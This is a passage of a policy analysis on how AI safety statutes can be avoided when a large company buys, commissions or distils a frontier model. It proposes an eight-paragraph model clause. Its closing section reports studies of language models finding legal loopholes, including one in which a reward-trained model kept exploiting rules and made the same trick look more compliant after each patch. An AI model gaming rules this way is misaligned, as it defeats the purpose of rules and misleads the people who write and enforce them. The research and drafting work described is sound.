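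| Substance over form | Owning or making the taxed thing | Whoever had real control and risk | In the English cases, yes; in the manufacturing cases, hardly | In US tax cases, usually the taxpayer |
| Linked steps and US merger review | Acquiring shares or assets above a set size | Both companies, before closing | Yes, for avoidance devices | The agencies, that the device was for avoidance |
| General anti-avoidance rules | A tax benefit that defeats the law's purpose | The taxpayer that gained | Yes | In Canada, the taxpayer on benefit and purpose, the government on abuse |
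| Lending in Illinois | Making a loan, or acquiring the main economic interest in it | The company that buys the loans | Under two of the four rules | The regulator or borrower, who held the interest |
| Carbon charge | Importing listed goods | The importer | Only for circumvention | The importer, if it wants a figure below the default |

Independent buyers of finished products mostly avoid the duties unless the statute expressly covers them. Illinois included anyone who acquires the main economic interest, and New York's first text included the recipient of full rights. Without such wording, courts have shifted duties only where the company named in the documents was a shell or the customer had directed the work and carried the risk. In those cases, judges asked who would lose money if the product failed and whether the maker could have sold it to anyone else.

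The cases differ on whether purpose matters. A general anti-avoidance rule applies only where there is a tax purpose, while an importer owes the carbon charge whatever its reasons for buying abroad. The carbon approach suits AI better as a main rule, because a model is equally dangerous whether or not its buyer meant to avoid the law. The cases also differ on who must supply the proof. An importer must produce the facts or pay more, but the American merger agencies have to find evidence of avoidance in the companies' own files.

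### Which event should trigger the duty

| Trigger | Where Buyer would owe duties | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training | None of the six deals | Misses every purchase |
| Causing training | Commissioned training | Disputes over what counts as causing |
| Acquiring | Weights purchase, commissioned training, exclusive licence if the statute counts licences | Covers a company that buys a model and never runs it |
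| Deploying | All six, once Buyer offers a product | Covers every company whose app relies on a model, but misses internal use |

A deployment trigger is the broadest option and by far the most expensive. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe a Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments from companies using AI in decisions about jobs, loans or insurance. They argue that, as worded, the bill might have required a small business to complete an assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

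A combined trigger avoids most of these problems. A large company would owe duties if it "trains the model, causes another person to train it, or puts it to use while holding the weights or the sole right to sell it". An ordinary API customer does none of these things. The words "puts it to use" cover internal use, which a trigger tied to public release would miss. They also remove the FRONTIER bill's incentive to leave a bought model unmodified, because Buyer is responsible either way.

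### Should the seller stay liable?

If the duties stay with the seller alone, Maker is responsible for a copy it can't inspect. If they pass entirely to the buyer, Maker can skip its own tests, sell the model and shut down. Making both companies liable for everything lets a regulator pursue either one, but each might assume the other is doing the work. A small lab would also face penalties for what a much larger company did with the model after the sale.

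A fairer clause divides the duties by copy: "Each company answers for the copies it holds. A sale does not end liability for earlier breaches." Under this clause, Buyer could not avoid the duties by leaving Maker one minor right, as it could have under New York's transfer clause. But if Maker dissolves without assets, nobody answers for its past breaches, so Maker's records have to be handed over with the weights.

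### Counting compute across a model's ancestry

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock and colleagues, 2024) describes two useful attempts at this problem in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The final version covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. If Buyer added 3 × 10^25 operations to Maker's 3 × 10^26, it would just reach the compute threshold, and the work would cost about $20 million, based on the $200 million assumed earlier for Maker's run. But the same addition to the 0.8 × 10^26 variant would fall outside the provision, because Maker's model was not a covered model.

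An earlier version also covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to match a model trained in 2024 with more than 10^26 operations. That would probably have included a good distilled model. But the benchmark stayed fixed at 2024 performance, so the clause would have covered more ordinary models every year.

A rule that adds up all the compute behind a model, whoever used it, covers the variant. The total is 0.8 × 10^26 plus 0.3 × 10^26, or 1.1 × 10^26, so Buyer would count as having trained a frontier model. Distillation needs its own wording, because the student starts with none of the teacher's weights. Epoch AI notes that current policies typically count only the student's run. Its example is DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the compute. At that ratio, a student of Maker's model would need only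 9 × 10^24 operations, below even the European threshold. DistilBERT was tiny by current standards, so the ratio may not hold at the frontier.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting teacher models and data curation but leaving out open resources. It warns that excluding discarded branches and repeated runs would let developers hide much of their work. The exception for open resources is a problem if it includes open weights, because a company that started from a published frontier model could then leave out the largest training run behind its own model.

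A rule that counts the compute used to train a model's ancestors needs a limit on what counts as an ancestor. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask what happens if a company uses a frontier model to discover a better architecture and then trains a much smaller model with it. Nobody could trace ideas reliably, so a workable rule would cover only inherited weights and outputs that the company collected for training. It would still work badly for merged models. Ball's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024) describes how the Japanese company Sakana AI used very little compute to combine open models into one that scored better than any of its parents. If two parents took 0.6 × 10^26 operations each, their merger would count as a frontier model at 1.2 × 10^26, even if it was only slightly better than either.

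### Signs of commissioned training

The Illinois rule on rights to buy loans is a good starting point. Under an AI version, a company would count as causing training if, before the training ends, it agrees to fund at least a quarter of the cost and gains either a right or duty to take the weights or the sole right to sell the model. The one-quarter threshold is arbitrary, but a fixed figure lets Buyer's lawyers know at signing whether Buyer meets it.

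Like the Illinois rule, this would settle the loan-and-option deal without looking into Buyer's plans. It would also cover the fixed-price order for "a good coding model by June", even if Buyer pays only on delivery, because the agreement to pay comes earlier. An investor that buys Maker's shares without any right to the model would have no duties. A cloud company with a right of first refusal would have none until it used that right.

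Five companies could each fund a fifth of a run and stay below the threshold. With the combined trigger, each large company would still become responsible when it received a copy and used it. Commissioned training therefore matters less than it did under SB 53. This test would mainly require Buyer to have its framework and security measures in place during the training instead of after it.

### The maker's safety record

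Ball and Ramakrishnan object to rules aimed at users partly because training creates some dangerous properties that users can hardly detect. A company that holds the weights can test much more than an ordinary user, but it still needs to know what happened during training. Maker should therefore have to keep a record of the total training compute, the models it built on, all its tests for dangerous abilities, the incidents it knew about and the faults it tried to train away. Before using the model, Buyer would have to obtain the record or run the missing tests itself, and assume the worst about anything it could not establish.

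The worst-case assumption removes a perverse incentive that Ball and Ramakrishnan identify. If duties applied only to models with known dangerous abilities, developers would be better off not looking for those abilities. Under this assumption, an untested model would get the same treatment as one that failed the test.

The drawback is greatest when the producer is far away or careless. A Beijing lab might never answer Buyer's request, and a false record would be hard to detect. Buyer could protect itself by holding back part of the price, but a company that downloads open weights for free doesn't have that option.

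### A purpose clause with listed factors

A purpose clause would cover arrangements that the drafters did not foresee. The regulator could consider whether:

- the maker had too few staff, chips or funds to train the model alone
- related companies split a run or a purchase without a business reason
- the buyer agreed to pay the maker's safety penalties
- the buyer had just cancelled its own training run
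- the contract forbade the parties to tell the regulator about the deal

Tax law has a rule similar to the last factor. *Indicator deep dive* (Michel 2026) explains that several countries make advisers or taxpayers report schemes with certain "hallmarks", such as a promise of confidentiality or a fee that rises with the tax saved. The United States began requiring reports from advisers in 1984 and from taxpayers in 2000. An AI law could require a large company to report any purchase of frontier weights that has one of the listed features. Fees tied to the saving would be a weak indicator of avoidance in AI, because the direct cost of complying is small compared with the price of a frontier model.

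No single factor should be enough to establish the purpose, because a company might cancel a training run simply because buying turned out cheaper. Once the regulator has established the purpose, it should not have to prove what Buyer would otherwise have done, the point on which the Australian tax office lost in *PepsiCo*. The regulator's order would apply from the date of the decision, so Buyer would have to assess the model from then on but would pay no penalty for the earlier period.

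### Rulemaking, advance rulings and safe harbours

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats a compute threshold as a first filter that needs an update mechanism. The EU has such a mechanism, and Third Way, an American think tank, notes that European regulators can also designate individual models below the threshold based on their capabilities. The final version of SB 1047 let an agency change the compute figures but fixed the $100 million cost floor in the statute. Bullock and colleagues point out that agencies can update definitions faster than legislatures, but companies can challenge a regulation on grounds that would not work against a statute.

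The regulator should be able to raise or lower the numbers, whereas the FRONTIER bill would only let it raise them. The regulator should not be able to change the basic trigger, because a court would be more likely to strike that down and companies would find it harder to plan.

An advance ruling would let Buyer describe a planned deal and get a binding answer, ideally within 30 days. Issuing these rulings requires staff who understand both model training and contracts, and New York's new office has barely begun hiring. If the office missed the deadline, the law would have to treat silence as either clearance or refusal. Clearance is better for small labs in a hurry to sell, but a busy office might then let through the deals it most needed to examine.

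A safe harbour protects a company that follows a set procedure. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting developers volunteer for certification by private bodies, under government oversight, in return for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse. A buyer could get similar protection if a certified body had tested the purchased model. Competing certifiers might lower their standards to attract clients, so Ball's proposal includes safeguards against that.

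### The model clause

These choices fit into eight short paragraphs. The figures are illustrative.

1. A company is large if it and its present affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.
2. A large company owes the full duties for a frontier model if it trains the model, causes another person to train it, or puts it to use while holding the weights or the sole right to sell it.
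3. A company causes training if, before the training ends, it agrees to fund a quarter or more of the cost and gains a right or duty to take the weights, or the sole right to sell the model. A right of first refusal counts only once the company uses it.
4. A model's compute includes the compute that anyone used to train a model whose weights it started from. It also includes the compute behind any model whose outputs the company collected to train it, if the company's own run took at least 10^25 operations.
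5. Whoever trains a frontier model must keep a safety record and hand it over with the weights or licence. A company that owes the full duties must obtain the record or run the tests itself before using the model, and must assume the worst about anything it cannot establish. A large company that, with its affiliates, buys more than a trillion tokens of a frontier model's output in a year must obtain that model's test results.
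6. Each company answers for the copies it holds and must secure unpublished weights from the day it receives them. A sale does not end liability for earlier breaches. No company need repeat work that another has done and published.
7. If avoiding these duties was one of the main purposes of an arrangement, the regulator may impose them, from the date of its decision, on the company that gains most from the model.
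8. The regulator may change the figures above, must answer questions about planned deals within 30 days, and may not penalise a company that followed its answer.

### The six deals under the clause

Buyer again has revenue of $20 billion, and Maker has $40 million and a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations.

| Deal | Who owes the full duties? | What could Buyer still try? |
|---|---|---|
| Share purchase | Maker, which Buyer's revenue makes large | Take a minority stake without control |
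| Weights purchase | Buyer, once it uses the model | Little; storing the weights unused still brings the security duty |
| Commissioned training | Buyer, from the day it agrees to fund the run | Fund less than a quarter, which delays the duties until it uses the model |
| Exclusive licence | Buyer, once it uses the model | Leave the model on Maker's servers and add a second licensee for show |
| Output purchase | Nobody; Buyer must obtain test results above a trillion tokens | Stay below a trillion tokens |
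| Purchase of outputs for distillation | Buyer, because 0.3 plus 3 makes 3.3 × 10^26 operations | Train a student with fewer than 10^25 operations, or hide the teacher |

Moving Maker's weights to another subsidiary after a share purchase no longer avoids the duties, because that subsidiary would hold and use the weights. The shell lab with no staff also stops mattering. A court would not have to decide who really trained the model, since Buyer ends up with it either way.

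The clause mostly doesn't cover purchases of a model's output. Buyer could sell 100 million people a chatbot that carries Buyer's name but runs entirely on Maker's servers, and owe only the duty to obtain test results. Extending the full duties to that deal would also impose them on thousands of companies that buy answers from a large lab that already owes them. A legislature could impose the duties on the buyer only when the seller is too small to owe them, but large companies would then have a reason to buy from large labs instead of small ones.

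It also misses small buyers. A start-up with revenue of $100 million could buy Maker's weights and serve millions of people without writing a framework. SB 53 doesn't require a framework from a small company that trains its own frontier model either, so the start-up doesn't avoid that duty by buying the weights, but the risk to the public remains.

Distillation is the hardest part to enforce. The regulator can apply the clause to Buyer's student only if it learns that Buyer collected the teacher's answers, and even then the clause would not cover a student trained with the DistilBERT ratio. In the variant where Maker's model took 0.8 × 10^26 operations, a student trained with a tenth of that would take 8 × 10^24, too few for the teacher's compute to count. A student trained with an eighth would bring the total to only 0.9 × 10^26, so it would not be a frontier model either.

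### Harmless purchases the clause would cover

A large hospital group that downloads an open-weight frontier model to summarise patient notes would hold the weights and use them, so it would owe the full duties, including a framework for catastrophic risk. A university with revenue above $500 million would owe the same duties if one of its laboratories ran the model for an experiment. Neither would add much risk, since anyone can already download the model.

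The worst-case assumption makes this worse. Many producers of open-weight models never publish their compute totals. If a company had to treat an unknown total as more than 10^26, Airbnb's customer service assistant could count as a frontier model, although nobody has shown that the version of Qwen behind it took that much compute. Allowing reasonable estimates, as the European Commission does, would help.

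Cloud companies also need an exception, because they hold the weights that customers store on their servers. A cloud company should not owe duties for models that customers run for themselves, but it should if it sells access to a model under its own name. A bank that lends Maker money and seizes the weights after a default would owe only the security duty until it used them.

### Rules, standards and who bears the uncertainty

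Most of the clause consists of rules, which specify in advance what a company must do. The paragraph on avoidance is a standard, which leaves a regulator or court to work out its exact meaning after the event. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow treats this timing as the essential difference. Rules take more work to write, and standards take more work to predict and apply, so a rule is worth writing when the same situation arises often. Companies rarely buy frontier models outright, which would favour a standard. But one purchase can affect millions of people, and a court might not settle the standard's meaning until after Buyer has retired the model.

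The tax scholar David Weisbach, in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999), argues for combining simple rules with an anti-abuse standard. Every simple rule treats some unusual transactions badly. This does little harm while those transactions are rare, but they become common once advisers notice the advantage and taxpayers seek them out. Without an anti-abuse standard, the legislature has to keep adding rules, as Canada did before 1988. Similarly, few labs today train a frontier model solely to sell every copy, but a gap in the law could make that a normal business.

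Companies can fairly complain that a standard gives them little notice, especially when it carries penalties. Orders that apply only to the future address much of this complaint, and advance rulings address more of it. ARI (2026), a policy group, reports that the Trump administration already prevents frontier model releases regularly, on criteria it has not specified. A published list of factors would give companies better notice than unspecified criteria do.

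Small labs hoping for a buyer worry instead about the sale price. Uncertainty could lower it, as the lending cases suggest, and so could the cost of writing a first framework. A large lab that already has a framework could add Maker's model to it cheaply, while a retailer or bank would have to write one. The clause could therefore lower bids from companies without a framework and steer small labs towards selling to the biggest AI companies.

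The regulator could publish a compute estimate and a standard risk assessment for each popular open-weight model, and let companies that use an unmodified version rely on them instead of doing the work themselves. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (2024) defends thresholds on similar grounds, since they spare start-ups from testing models that are very unlikely to be dangerous. The list of models would need constant updating, and it would be least useful in the first weeks after a release, before the regulator had assessed the new model.

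### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid many of these definitions by regulating companies. Their sample text covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that spending changes less abruptly than training methods do. A rule could then require a covered company to report regularly on any model it is "training, storing, or deploying", without anyone having to decide what counts as a new model.

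For a company that already spends that much, this solves the purchase problem better than the model clause does. Buyer's reports would cover Maker's weights if it bought them, because they would be among the models it stores. The reports would also cover a product built on Maker's answers, because Buyer would be deploying a system. Nobody would need to add up the compute used to train a model and the earlier models it was built from.

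Suppose Buyer spends only $100 million a year on AI research and Maker spent $200 million on its training run. Neither company meets the sample threshold, and their combined spending after a share purchase wouldn't meet it either, so all six deals would fall outside the rule. The price of finished weights probably wouldn't count toward the threshold, because the sample text refers to activity "intended to develop or train" models. When a rule regulates the company, avoidance therefore depends on how the rule defines a covered company.

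A legislature could also count money spent on buying and running models. With a $1 billion threshold, Buyer's $300 million purchase would still leave it outside the law. A $100 million threshold would cover Buyer, but it would also start to cover large companies that merely use a lot of AI. A separate paragraph for companies that acquire frontier weights seems more precise than lowering the general threshold.

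Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a related objection, that a developer might divide its spending among several companies. They reply that courts and regulators already have ways to deal with this, such as the common control tests in banking, and that so few companies work at the frontier that bad-faith evasion would be obvious. This reply is convincing for a corporate group that splits itself up, but it does not help with Buyer and Maker, which have separate owners. They also concede that a company-based law may be inadequate once dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and those are the models a buyer can most easily get.

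A self-regulatory body would have the same difficulty. Lawfare reports that the US executive branch is considering one for AI, and describes a design whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers. If "developer" meant the company that trained the model, Buyer would not be a member.

### AI systems that look for loopholes

Buyers' lawyers can now use language models to help find gaps in a statute. In August 2025, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme reported in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* that a language model had found an apparently new way to reduce US tax. In *Legal Zero-Days*, published the same month, Sadler and Sherburn (2025) looked for undiscovered flaws in the law that could cause serious disruption before any court could act, like the one behind Australia's 2017 dual citizenship crisis. They concluded that the models of the time might not find such flaws reliably.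 Diakopoulos (2026), in *Legal Zero-Days as a Novel Security Risk for AI Agents*, adds that such a flaw must also be slow to repair. An ordinary gap in an AI safety law would rarely meet that definition, but it could still let a company avoid its duties.

By November 2026, researchers had used language models to find what they called a substantial number of vulnerabilities in German law, all previously unrecorded as far as they knew. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Hacking the Law*, quotes their view that courts "absorb most exploits through interpretation" but that cheap legal reasoning could overwhelm this defence. The researchers published only examples they thought would do no serious harm, so outsiders cannot judge the rest. Shapiro (2026), in *Posting Through the Singularity*, also expects machines to find loopholes before lawyers do.

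The most detailed experiment is by Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They took 32 real sets of rules that authorities had amended to close loopholes, removed the amendments, and built a simulation of each. They then trained a model to propose strategies, rewarding those that scored well under the rules, without telling it to look for loopholes. After each round, they added a rule against every successful trick.

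The trained model rediscovered 61.25% of the historical loopholes. In the simulation of airline fares, one strategy matched nine of the ten amendments, including the ban on "hidden city" tickets, where a traveller books a longer trip and leaves at the stopover. In longer runs on five of the simulations, the model kept finding loopholes through 100 rounds of new rules. Later strategies often used the same basic trick while looking more compliant, because many of the added rules addressed the wording of the last strategy instead of its mechanism.

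The model may have recalled some of the historical loopholes, since they were public and it had probably been exposed to many of them. Sampling many answers from the untrained version recovered 53.75%. On 40 invented sets of rules, the trained model did no better overall than simpler search methods. Other language models scored the results, although the main scoring model agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 sampled cases. The results may also understate what is now possible, because Liu and colleagues used only fairly small open-weight models, far weaker than the best ones a company can now buy.

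New York's dropped transfer clause would have been easy to exploit in this way. Buyer could have avoided it by leaving Maker one right, and if the legislature had then changed the clause to cover transfers of "nearly all" rights, Buyer would have left Maker two or three. A trigger based on holding and using the weights is harder to avoid, because Buyer wants the model in order to use it. The fixed figures in the model clause, including the quarter share of funding and the trillion tokens, can still be exploited.

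Liu and colleagues suggest using the same method to test a draft law before it takes effect, with human experts checking each supposed loophole. A legislature could give several models the draft and the six deals, and ask each for the cheapest arrangement that leaves Buyer without duties. The regulator would need to repeat the test after enactment, because Buyer can run the same search on the final text whenever a new model comes out.
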